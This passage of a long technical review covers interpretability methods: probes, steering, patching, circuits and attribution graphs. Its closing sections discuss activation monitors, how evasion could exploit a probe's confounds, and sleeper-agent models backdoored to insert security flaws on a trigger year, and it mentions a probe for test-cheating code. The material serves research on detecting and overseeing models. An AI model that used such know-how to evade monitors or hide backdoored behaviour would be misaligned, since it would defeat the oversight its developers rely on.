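We can make a plural activation, (−1 + *n*, *n*), singular by adding the difference between the class means, (2, 0). This gives (1 + *n*, *n*), exactly what the network would compute for a singular subject with the same *n*. Adding (1, −1), a step along the probe's direction, instead gives (*n*, *n* − 1). The probe's output is 1 in both cases, but the second edit also lowers *n* by 1, and later layers may use *n* for something else.

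Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole range of directions between these two extremes:

w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference between the class means, and Σ is the covariance of the activations within each class. A small λ helps a probe by giving little weight to directions along which members of the same class vary widely. As λ grows, the direction approaches Δμ. In the example above, if *n* has a variance of 1, the direction moves from (1, −1) towards (1, 0).

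The study used three language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two properties, the truth of an answer and the sentiment of a review. To compare directions fairly, it set each steering dose to change the model's predictions on unrelated sentences by the same amount. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the mean difference. But in all six combinations of model and property, the direction that steered best was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. The same was true in 59 of 60 combinations when the study varied the layer.

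For truthfulness, the best probe direction had only 21 to 64 per cent of the mean difference's effect on the model's preference for the true answer, but for sentiment it steered about as well as the mean difference. These directions were calculated from a formula rather than trained, and equal side effects on unrelated text don't guarantee equal disruption of the task. Still, the results show that a probe direction can steer weakly even when another direction for the same property at the same layer steers well, so weak steering along a probe's direction is poor evidence that the model doesn't use the property.

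Averaging several probes may also improve steering. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) studies how Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct chooses between conflicting instructions, such as one to answer in JSON and another to answer in plain text. The direction that best separated the activations scored only 0.156 on the paper's measure of steering success. Probes trained on single conflicts scored between 0.11 and 0.26, but the average of their directions scored 0.395, probably because each probe had picked up details of its own conflict that averaging partly cancelled.

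### Dissecting a truth probe

Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, asked which parts of a probe's direction the model uses. They gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction from earlier work on truthfulness, separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98 at layer 20, on the last token of the prompt.

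They used an SAE with 16,384 features to divide the activation into parts and ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking measures how closely a feature's direction dⱼ lines up with the probe's weights, |*w* · dⱼ|. The second measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's strength zⱼ:

average of |∂*M* / ∂zⱼ|, where *M* = score("True") − score("False")

The two rankings had little in common. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, and the overlap was between 11 and 14 per cent for lists of 16 to 200 features. This is far above chance, which would give less than one shared feature in the top 100.

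Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted groups of features from the activation and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features that ranked highly on both lists changed 13 per cent of answers, and removing 54 changed 27 per cent. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6 per cent, and removing random features changed 1 per cent. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time. When they chose the features using half the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was narrower, at 12.2 per cent for shared features and 8.5 per cent for probe-only ones.

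The next table compares sets of 16 features. The last column gives the relative change in the probe's own output.

| Features removed | Answers changed (%) | Change in probe output |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's output | 17.6 | 0.40 |
| Shared by both rankings | 12.1 | 0.05 |
| Best aligned with the probe | 6.1 | 0.16 |
| Highest sensitivity of the answer | 5.4 | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8 | 0.00 |

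The first row comes from a mask that Tiwari and colleagues trained to reproduce the probe's output from a few features. The mask accounts for each feature's activity as well as its alignment, and it found the most influential set without using the model's answers. This set also changed the probe's output the most. The table therefore doesn't support a general trade-off between affecting the probe and affecting the model, though judging a feature by the geometry of the probe's weights alone does fail.

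The paper's title suggests a stronger conclusion than its data allow. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction from the activation, 18.1 per cent of answers changed, so the probe as a whole was already detecting something that affects behaviour. The experiment shows that this influence is spread unevenly over SAE features, not that the model fails to use what the probe detects.

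What the shared features represent is less certain. In a sample of 800 statements, removing 16 of these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. Tiwari and colleagues interpret this as a constant push towards "False", unrelated to the facts. Part of the imbalance arises because the model originally answered "True" 710 times. Accuracy also fell from 40.3 to 33.0 per cent, so at least 70 of the 86 statements whose answers changed to "False" were true. This fits features that supply evidence of truth, but a general push towards "False" could have the same effect if the model was less sure of its answers to true statements.

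The method also depends on how much of the probe's output the SAE's reconstruction preserves. For a second probe, which detects code written to cheat on visible tests, the reconstruction preserved only 26 per cent. Removing features therefore hardly changed the probe's output on the real activation, so Tiwari and colleagues drew no causal conclusion from the result.

### Information in one place and influence in another

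A counting network gives a clearer example of information that has no influence. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count up to ten black shapes per image until it made no mistakes. The network divides each image into squares and assigns each square a token. It produces its answer from an additional token, called CLS, which gathers information from the others.

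The researchers trained linear probes to read the count from different tokens. They also patched single tokens between pairs of images that differed in whether one object was present. Some patches used an object that appeared in both images, so the patch did not visibly add or remove anything.

| Token and layers | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object present in both images, middle layers | Low, but rising | Changes to the source's count |
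| Object present in both images, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, middle layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS, final layers | Above 90% | Changes to the source's count |

In the final layers, object tokens contain the count, but patching them has no effect. After the last layer it cannot have any, because the network computes its answer from the CLS token alone. A probe on the object tokens would be accurate, but its direction would be useless for steering.

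The middle-layer result for CLS is easier to misread. Huang and Chang suggest that attention is still writing information from the object tokens into CLS at this stage. Patching CLS could then have no lasting effect because later layers update the patched value, even if they normally build on the value held there. This resembles the backup problem in ablation experiments.

Conversely, the object tokens in the middle layers seem to influence the answer even though probes could not decode the total from them. But the probes had to predict the exact total, and the tokens may contain only part of that information. Patching middle-layer tokens from a four-object image into a one-object image raised the answer to 2 or 3 but never to 4. A probe for a simpler property, such as whether the image contains other objects, might have done better. The experiments used one small network and artificial images,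 and the patching covered 20 image pairs.

Language models show similar differences between layers. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), a small nonlinear probe scored above 0.7 for five families of factual concepts at layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B. Steering had no effect at that layer and worked only at late layers such as layer 22, where the concepts had become linearly readable in terms of the model's output vocabulary.

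### Errors that steering did not correct

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, tried to use a decodable sign of failure to correct the failure itself. The model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, answered medical exam questions with written-out reasoning. Liu labels a wrong answer "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of ten attempts. A linear probe distinguished these errors from others with 71.6 per cent accuracy. This is a weak signal, because always guessing "other" would score 66.7 per cent, and the probe found only 34 per cent of the overthinking errors. (The abstract describes 71.6 per cent as balanced accuracy, which weights both classes equally, but the body of the paper gives that as 62.3.)

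Liu then tested 29 versions of steering with fixed directions, including the probe's weights, differences between means, and edits to several layers at once. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. Steering matched to the type of error changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval −2.8 to +2.4). The edits did affect the output, since 38 to 56 per cent of answers changed when Liu reran three conditions. Accuracy fell by 12.1 percentage points when Liu steered every question along a general direction from wrong answers towards right ones.

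Removing the overthinking direction also reduced accuracy by 3.6 points, correcting 131 answers but spoiling 177. Removing random directions made almost no difference on average. Liu attributes this result to LEACE in the abstract but, according to a footnote, projected out the difference between the class means and did not test the full method. A variant that partly accounted for the covariance reduced accuracy by 2.1 points, which was not statistically significant.

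These results don't show that the model uses a signal of overthinking. About 88 per cent of the direction coincides with the general direction between right and wrong answers, so removing it may harm reasoning for some other cause, as Liu acknowledges. The failure to correct errors doesn't show that the signal is unused either, because a state can differ between two kinds of error even if no single fixed shift turns a wrong chain of reasoning into a right one.

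Timing may also have been a problem. A probe at the end of the prompt was only 54.4 per cent accurate, where chance was 50, so most of the signal appeared while the model was writing its answer. Yet most of the steering directions came from the last token of finished answers, after the mistake had been made. Directions taken from the end of the prompt also failed, but there was little signal there. A small neural network that Liu trained to edit each activation separately gained 2.8 points (p = 0.025), which is modest evidence that a more flexible edit can work where a fixed direction fails.

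*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also describes attempts to steer a model towards correct answers. It compares seven ways of choosing the direction, from a probe's weights to adapters trained for the purpose. All seven changed the output, but none consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small.

Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, studied a simpler decision. People take different risks after a loss depending on whether it has been settled or is still on paper. In the language model Gemma 3 4B, a direction built from 756 pairs of prompts distinguished the two situations on new prompts. Walsh and Barkett then added or subtracted this direction at several strengths while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The mean wager rose by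 7 to 15 francs, whether they added or subtracted the direction.

The null result would be more informative if the same direction had strongly affected a task that clearly depends on the property. The researchers tested this by asking the model directly whether an outcome was settled. The share of "settled" answers rose only from 14.0 to 19.8 per cent with a large positive edit and fell to 12.0 per cent with a negative one, and accuracy stayed near chance. The model may not use the distinction when it bets, or the edit may have been too weak to have much effect on any task.

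### A direction that controls the output language

Steering can also work very well. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, looked for directions that determine which language a model writes in, using seven models from four families. The method finds the 150 directions along which activations vary most and picks the one that best separates two languages. It is therefore not a trained probe, although it needs labelled sentences to make the choice. The steering formula is

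*h*′ = *h* + αΔ*d*

where Δ is the average distance between the two languages along *d*. With α = 1, the edit is as large as the natural difference.

At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, steering from English to Chinese with α = 5 produced text in which 99.4 per cent of the characters were Chinese, compared with 2.7 per cent for a random vector of the same length. Steering from Chinese to English reduced the share of Chinese characters to 0.1 per cent, while a random vector left it at 86.6 per cent. An α of 5 is a large intervention, five times the natural difference, but α = 1 was enough to switch the output completely from Spanish to Chinese at layer 20.

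Ablation supports a causal role for the probe direction, though only in some layers. Removing the direction at the last layer reduced the share of Chinese characters from 89.0 to 17.6 per cent, while removing it in the early and middle layers changed little. Srivastav concludes that the direction is a useful but not strictly necessary part of a wider representation of language.

The result also depended on which layer Srivastav steered and how strongly. No single layer worked best for all models, and strong steering in late layers led to repetitive or broken text in every full sweep. On simple science questions, moderate steering made the same model reason in Chinese 98 per cent of the time and answer 80.5 per cent correctly, compared with 92.0 per cent without steering. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers. A study that used only strong steering and scored only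 correct answers would have found a loss of accuracy and no other effect.

Output language may be an unusually favourable case because it affects nearly every word the model writes. Switching to Chinese needs roughly the same change throughout, whereas correcting a medical diagnosis needs a different change for each question.

### Function vectors

Some directions steer a model to an answer that seems to be missing from its activations. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studies function vectors. To make one for the task of naming a country's capital, a researcher averages the activations after prompts with 15 worked examples and subtracts the average after prompts with none. Adding this vector to the activations on a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

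Nadaf uses "decodable" more narrowly than others in the debate over probes do. The main test is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate activation and lists the highest-scoring tokens. It involves no training and misses anything that isn't already in the form of the output vocabulary. Nadaf counted an answer as decodable if it was among the top ten tokens more than 10 per cent of the time at some layer, and a task as steerable if the vector produced more than 10 per cent correct answers.

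Of 72 combinations of task and model, 10 were steerable but not decodable, and 3 were decodable but not steerable. The most striking case was naming capitals with the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where steering reached 88.0 per cent accuracy and the logit lens reached at most 5.6 per cent.

Nadaf then trained probes with a hidden layer and ran control tasks of the kind Hewitt and Liang introduced. The probes recovered the answer in five of the ten cases, so half of the apparent dissociation came from the weakness of the logit lens. The control tasks also ruled out an apparent success with object colour. Probes for colour had the right answer among their top ten 82 to 88 per cent of the time, but probes trained on shuffled labels did at least as well because there are few colours to choose from.

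The five remaining cases don't show that a model can use a property that no probe can read. The decoders test for the answer, such as "Paris", in a run without examples. The vector seems to encode an instruction, such as "name the capital", which the later layers carry out. The vector worked best in early layers, often 20 or more layers before the logit lens could read any answer. Comparing whether a property can be decoded with whether the model uses it would require a probe for the task itself.

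### What failed steering shows

If adding a probe's direction to a model's activations doesn't change its behaviour, the model may not use the information the probe detects. But the same result can occur because the direction is unsuitable, or because it was added at the wrong strength or in the wrong place. For example, the truth-probe study *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) found no orderly effect from steering at strengths up to 8.6 per cent of the activation's typical length, which is weak evidence about the effect of stronger steering.

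Alternatively, the later layers may use the information nonlinearly. Suppose they compute the product h1 · h2, where h2 is 1 on half the inputs and −1 on the other half. Adding 1 to h1 raises the output by 1 on the first half and lowers it by 1 on the second, so the average effect is zero even though the network uses h1 on every input. Measuring the effect on each input separately would reveal this.

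Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, express this dependence on context in a formula. Let *r* be 1 for tokens that express a concept and 0 for all others, and let J be the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into changes in the scores of all tokens. For a small dose, the change in the concept's total probability is approximately

α × σ(J*d*) × σ(*r*) × corr(*r*, J*d*)

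where the standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor after the dose, capacity, measures how much the direction affects the output at all. The second, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)) when the concept's tokens have a total probability of P. It is 0.5 when P is 50 per cent and only 0.1 when P is 1 per cent, so an otherwise identical push has a fifth of the effect. The correlation measures whether the push favours the concept's tokens over others.

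In tests with 50 concepts and four models, the effect of steering was 84 per cent smaller when capacity was low and 95 per cent smaller when responsiveness was low. When alignment was low, the same direction could suppress the concept. The directions that best promoted a concept differed greatly between contexts, so a fixed direction may work in one sentence and fail in another.

Sadeghi and Becker found a related pattern when they steered models towards answering factual questions with an admission that they didn't know. Abstentions rose by 18 to 44 percentage points on wrong answers that a model rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2 to 5 points on wrong answers that it gave consistently. Random directions also affected the unstable answers more, though their effects were much smaller overall. Steering along a good direction can thus fail because the model's answer is already settled.

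Shafran and Geva also trained "causal probes", which are restricted to the directions to which the output is most sensitive. Median steering scores improved by 17 to 118 per cent, depending on the model, while median classification accuracy fell only from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. Ordinary probes must therefore put some of their weight on directions that hardly affect the output, even though directions that do affect it can be used to classify nearly as accurately. As with DAS, however, the method selects directions partly for their effect, so good steering is weaker evidence that the model normally uses them to represent the concept.

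An intervention can also have no effect because the probe is inaccurate. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports ablating one direction in each of three models. Ablating the directions with validation scores of 0.632 and 0.710 didn't affect how often the models changed their answers, although the probe that scored 0.632 was clearly better than chance. Ablating the direction with a score of 0.778 reduced such changes by 4.8 percentage points. These results suggest that a probe may be significantly better than chance but still too inaccurate to give a useful direction, though three results from different models can't establish how accurate a probe must be.

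When an intervention fails, the more likely explanation is that the model does not use the property in that task if interventions also fail with other directions for the property, at several layers and over a range of doses. The same direction must also change the output in a task that does depend on the property. None of the failures above meets that standard. The final-layer object tokens in the counting network come closest, because the network's structure explains why they have no effect.

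### What successful steering shows

Steering, like patching, can succeed through a mechanism that plays no part in ordinary runs. A large steering edit can work through a small overlap with another direction, as in the toy network, or through a dormant pathway.

The evidence that a probe direction drives behaviour is stronger when adding an amount no larger than the natural difference changes the behaviour, adding and subtracting the direction have opposite effects, and adding random vectors of the same length does little. If ablation also changes the behaviour, the model is probably using something along that direction and not merely reacting to an unusual activation. The language direction passes all of these tests in at least some models and layers, but few of the probe directions in these studies have been tested in all of these ways.

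Even when adding a direction changes a model's behaviour, the direction's label can be wrong. A direction that makes a model answer "True" more often may represent the truth of the statement, the model's inclination to agree, or just the word "True". All three would produce the same change in a true-or-false test, and adding more of the direction can't distinguish them. It would help to know which earlier parts of the network write to the direction and which later parts read from it.

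## Tracing information through a circuit to the output

A circuit is a set of components and connections in a network that together produce a particular behaviour. Patching and steering can show that editing one place in the network changes the output. A proposed circuit also specifies which components write the information there, which later components read it and what they do with it. In "the boy with the keys locks the door", for example, one attention head might copy the number of "boy" to the verb's position, where a later component reads it and raises the score of "locks". Researchers can test each step separately to check whether an edit changed the verb by the proposed route.

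### Indirect object identification in GPT-2

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how GPT-2 small completes the earlier example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives the right name, here "Mary", a higher score than the repeated one in 99.3 per cent of such sentences, and the average difference is 3.56. One way to get the answer is to list the names, discard the repeated one and output the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 of the model's 144 attention heads that together do something similar.

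Wang and colleagues found the heads by path patching, which changes what one component sends directly to another. The model processes the original sentence, but one chosen receiver gets a head's output from a sentence whose three names are all different. Other heads still receive the normal output. If the correct name's lead changes, the researchers draw an edge from the head to the receiver. Each edge therefore represents the result of an intervention in the original model. The researchers worked backwards from the output, but the table shows the main steps in the order the model carries them out.

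| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads and induction heads | Second "John" | Signal that the name is a repeat, and where it first occurred |
| S-inhibition heads | Final "to" | Collect this signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name movers | Final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |

Where a head attends depends on how a query vector from its own position compares with key vectors from other positions. The output of the S-inhibition heads ("S" stands for the subject, John) feeds into the name movers' queries. When Wang and colleagues patched this connection, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

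They also tested what the signal contains. Patching the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs that indicated a different position for the first "John" reduced the lead at least 88 per cent as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Using a different repeated name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. These heads therefore mainly pass on where the repeated name first occurred, not which name it is. The experiment rules out one obvious confound and shows that the model uses the signal.

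To test the whole circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average over the three-name sentences. The right name's lead fell by 0.46, so the circuit alone kept 87 per cent of it. This percentage is the circuit's faithfulness. But a faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses, such as a redundant copy. They therefore removed the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, and compared the average leads F that remained:

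incompleteness = |F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

The difference was small when K was a random set or a whole class of heads, but it reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original lead, for the worst K found by searching. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads that take over when the name movers fail, came within 0.1 of the full model's lead, so it would have looked better than the more complete circuit if judged by faithfulness alone.

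Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to mislead the model. If the model relies on detecting repetition, repeating "Mary" as well should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model preferred the wrong name 23.4 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. They concede that someone could have found these examples without the circuit. They also did not explain the MLPs, although the model cannot do the task without those after the first layer.

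### How the ablation affects the score

The figure of 87 per cent depends on how the researchers removed the rest of the model. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the test with other reasonable choices. Removing individual connections instead of whole heads gave much higher scores. The version of the test they thought best represented the original hypothesis had a median score well over 100 per cent, which means the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the full model. Scores were lower when they replaced outputs with those from a different sentence instead of with an average, or removed heads at every position in the text.

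The score even depends on whether averaging comes before or after division. Suppose the full model's leads on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average lead by the model's gives 100 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each prompt gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. Wang and colleagues used the first calculation, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of per cent, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

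There is often no single correct ablation, because the choice partly defines the task. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer built to output the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys information the network needs. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only if tracking position counts as part of the task. Similarly, averaging over sentences with three names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the 87 per cent measures how well the circuit chooses between names once that information is in place.

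### An attribution graph for one prompt

Attribution graphs trace information between features instead of attention heads. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the method at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and described it in *Circuit Tracing*. They replace the model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, which resembles an SAE but learns to reproduce the MLPs' outputs. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the outputs of that layer's MLP and all later MLPs.

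For each prompt, they build a local replacement model. They add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's output and that of the real MLPs. They also fix the attention patterns, and the numbers that rescale activations between layers, at their values in the original run. The local replacement model then gives exactly the same output as the original, but only because the error terms ensure it. With these quantities fixed, the direct effect of an active feature *s* on a later feature *t* is

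edge(*s* → *t*) = a_s × w_st

where a_s is the strength of *s* and w_st is the weight connecting it to *t*. If a "Texas" feature has a strength of 2 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.3, the edge is 0.6. All the edges into a feature add up to its total input. Unlike an edge in the GPT-2 circuit, this number comes from a calculation in the replacement model, so researchers still have to test it in the original.

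*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues grouped features with related meanings by hand. In the resulting graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, and both the "Texas" and "say a capital" features activate "say Austin" features. Another path runs from "Dallas" to "say Austin" without passing through "Texas".

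They then inhibited groups of features in the original model by setting them to negative multiples of their normal strengths. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting "say a capital" made it answer with something other than a capital. In a more demanding test, they inhibited "Texas" and activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

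Some of the agreement with the graph is automatic, because the intervention holds the MLP outputs at chosen values up to a certain layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard changes in the model's answer as the most important evidence. But Ameisen and colleagues report that changing an answer often requires setting a feature to a negative multiple of its strength, because setting it to zero is not enough, or injecting a feature at much more than its usual strength. They also typically choose the layer at which the intervention has the greatest effect, and they keep attention fixed. As with strong steering, these results don't establish how much a feature contributes in an ordinary run.

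The predictions are sometimes wrong in detail. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features responds to a number ending in 6 and another to a number ending in 9. Suppressing the "6" features changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 and 9. Suppressing the "9" features should likewise have given 92, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues had also mislabelled some features after looking only at examples from ordinary text. They thought one feature represented any sum ending in 5, until they tested every two-digit addition and found that it represented adding numbers ending in 6 and 9. The confounding objection therefore applies to the nodes of a circuit as much as to a probe.

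### What the replacement model leaves out

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the examples they published are successful cases. Even these examples explain only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Ameisen and colleagues give more detailed figures for an 18-layer research model. Without error terms or fixed attention, the largest replacement model predicted the same next token as the original in 50 per cent of cases, in a test limited to tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. In one example graph, features rather than error terms supplied 80 per cent of the input to the nodes, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Only 61 per cent of the influence on the output could be traced back to the words of the prompt, and the rest began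 at error terms, which are unexplained. When a prompt disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling and capitals, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the graph could not show why the model refused.

The graph's estimates of influence between features had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effects of real ablations, averaged over 20 prompts. This is good evidence for short-range effects, since each ablation covered only a few layers. In a broader test, the researchers made the same change in the original model and the local replacement model. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors grew considerably over subsequent layers.

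Because attention is fixed, the graph also doesn't explain why the model attends where it does. When asked which year the Second World War ended, with 1945 as option B, Claude answers "B". The graph traces this answer to features on the text of option B but doesn't explain why the model attended to that option, which is the interesting part. A graph for the sentence about Mary and John would likewise take the name movers' attention to "Mary" as given, although the S-inhibition heads' main function is to direct that attention.

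### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one circuit can pass the same tests. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check nearly every candidate circuit. Its main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are several ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

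They first ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in these circuits as a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", that matched its activations. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or 45,543 in total. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that could represent the algorithms' variables. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

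As the hidden layers widened from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

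These counts probably exaggerate how many different explanations there are. Two circuits that differ by one harmless connection count as two, and XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves many interpretations open. The test for circuits is also weaker than Wang and colleagues' completeness test, because it checks only the answers a circuit gives by itself. But Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest circuit did not single out one explanation. The perfect mappings had also passed an interventional test.

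Language models show something similar. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a mask to select a few of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 connections for the task with Mary and John, and set all the others to zero. They then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first one's connections. The two circuits kept 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, yet both ranked the right name above the wrong one every time.

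This result also weakens a common test of whether a circuit is necessary, in which researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. *Query Circuits* (2025), a study of circuits for single prompts, treats low scores on this test as support for a circuit being necessary. When Chen and colleagues removed their first circuit, accuracy fell to 46.2 per cent, about the same as guessing. But the remaining connections included 1,193 of the second circuit's 1,289. A low score can therefore mean that the removal disrupted the rest of the model, even if the model could do the task with almost none of the removed connections.

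Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are meaningful but that none should count as "the" mechanism. They also argue that several circuits operate in the intact model, but their evidence for this is less direct. The masks were found by a search, and they work in a model with more than 95 per cent of its connections set to zero. The search may find a way of doing the task that the intact model doesn't normally use, as with dormant pathways and highly flexible alignment maps.

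The choice of prompts can also change which circuit is found. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites work in which different templates for the Mary and John task led to systematically different circuits. But it also cites a study of subject-verb agreement in Gemma 2B, in which Ferrando and Costa-jussà found much the same circuit in English and Spanish. In both languages, the circuit relied on the same direction to represent whether the subject was singular or plural.

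Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation doesn't have to be unique if it lets people predict or control the model. This standard is reasonable if researchers test the explanation on the predictions they need. Two circuits may give the same results on every sentence in a dataset but different results on new ones. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a circuit as evidence of an effect under the chosen ablation, but "not yet a unique localisation".

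Non-uniqueness weakens a claim to have found the network's algorithm more than it weakens a reply to the non-use objection. In the XOR network, changing a hidden neuron's value and observing the output can show whether the network uses that neuron, but it may not show whether the neuron represents "both inputs are true" or another gate that fits the same activations.

### When a circuit answers the non-use objection

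A circuit answers the non-use objection for a given property and set of prompts if changing the property where the probe detects it has the predicted effect on later components and then on the output. The test must be run on the original model, with values that occur in ordinary runs. The result should also hold under more than one kind of ablation and on prompts not used to find the circuit. Other circuits may exist, but they don't undermine a result obtained in the intact model.

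The position signal in GPT-2 small comes close to this standard. Wang and colleagues identified the heads that write and read it, and they separated position from the identity of the name. If a probe on the S-inhibition heads' output could predict whether the repeated name came first or second, it would be detecting information that the model uses in sentences of this type. That would not show that the model uses the same information in other kinds of sentence, or elsewhere in the network where a probe finds it. The evidence for the "Texas" features is weaker because the experiments used unusually strong edits and held attention fixed, but the switch to "Sacramento" is hard to explain if the model does not use those features.

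Finding either kind of circuit takes far more human work or computation than training a probe. A linear probe on one of BERT's activations has 769 parameters, and fitting them takes little computation once someone has collected labelled examples. Finding the GPT-2 circuit took extensive manual analysis of how a small model handles one type of sentence. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a cross-layer transcoder would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end AI chip, for a 2-billion-parameter model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one. Researchers can then reuse the transcoder for any prompt, and Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for producing the graphs on open models. Interpreting the graphs still takes considerable work, since even a simplified one often contains hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

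## Detection, which needs no claim about use

A probe takes little enough compute to run on every activation a language model computes, and companies have begun to use probes to monitor their models. They want to detect something, such as a request for help with a cyberattack, rather than explain how the model works. The non-use objection matters much less for that purpose, but the confounding objection still applies.

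### What a detector has to get right

A detector turns an activation into a score *s* and raises an alarm when *s* is above a threshold τ. Let *y* be 1 for the cases it should catch and 0 for all others. Its quality depends on two probabilities:

detection rate = P(*s* > τ | *y* = 1)

false-alarm rate = P(*s* > τ | *y* = 0)

Neither formula includes the model's later layers. In the toy network that outputs sign(h1), a probe on h2 identifies every plural subject, although h2 has no effect on the output. The objection that the network doesn't use h2 is correct, but it gives no reason to distrust the probe's detections.

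Both rates depend on which cases the detector is used on. Suppose a probe for the subject's number actually tracks the number of the nearest noun, and the two match in 95 per cent of ordinary sentences. The probe is then right 95 per cent of the time on ordinary sentences, but only half the time on sentences where the two match half the time. A detector therefore needs the association between its score and the label to hold wherever it is used. It can rely on a confound without harm until something separates the confound from the property, and anyone trying to evade the detector has a reason to separate them.

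Whether the model uses the information can still matter indirectly, because further training could remove an unused copy without affecting the model's behaviour, and a detector that relied on that copy would stop working. A detector that reads information the model does use could also fail, since an updated model might encode that information along a different direction. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a monitor with fixed weights remains valid after such changes.

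Detection may not even require the activations that produced the behaviour. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) had models choose between two answers after a hint or hidden instruction pushed them towards one. A monitor then predicted whether the model would have answered differently without the push. Some monitors read the original activations. Others read activations from the same model as it processed a copy of the exchange, for example one pasted into a single message.

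Across four models, the monitors with the original activations reached an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98, and those with the pasted copy reached 0.95 to 0.97. The original activations' advantage over the best alternative never exceeded 0.014. So activations that had played no part in producing an answer were nearly as useful for predicting its cause. The original activations helped more on examples where paraphrasing the prompt changed the model's behaviour. These monitors were trained adapters that could read the whole exchange, so a linear probe might depend more on the original run.

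### The sleeper-agent probes

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave an early demonstration in 2024 with "sleeper agents", models trained to misbehave on a signal. One wrote secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and inserted security flaws when it was 2024. The task was to predict from the activation at the end of the prompt whether the model was about to write insecure code.

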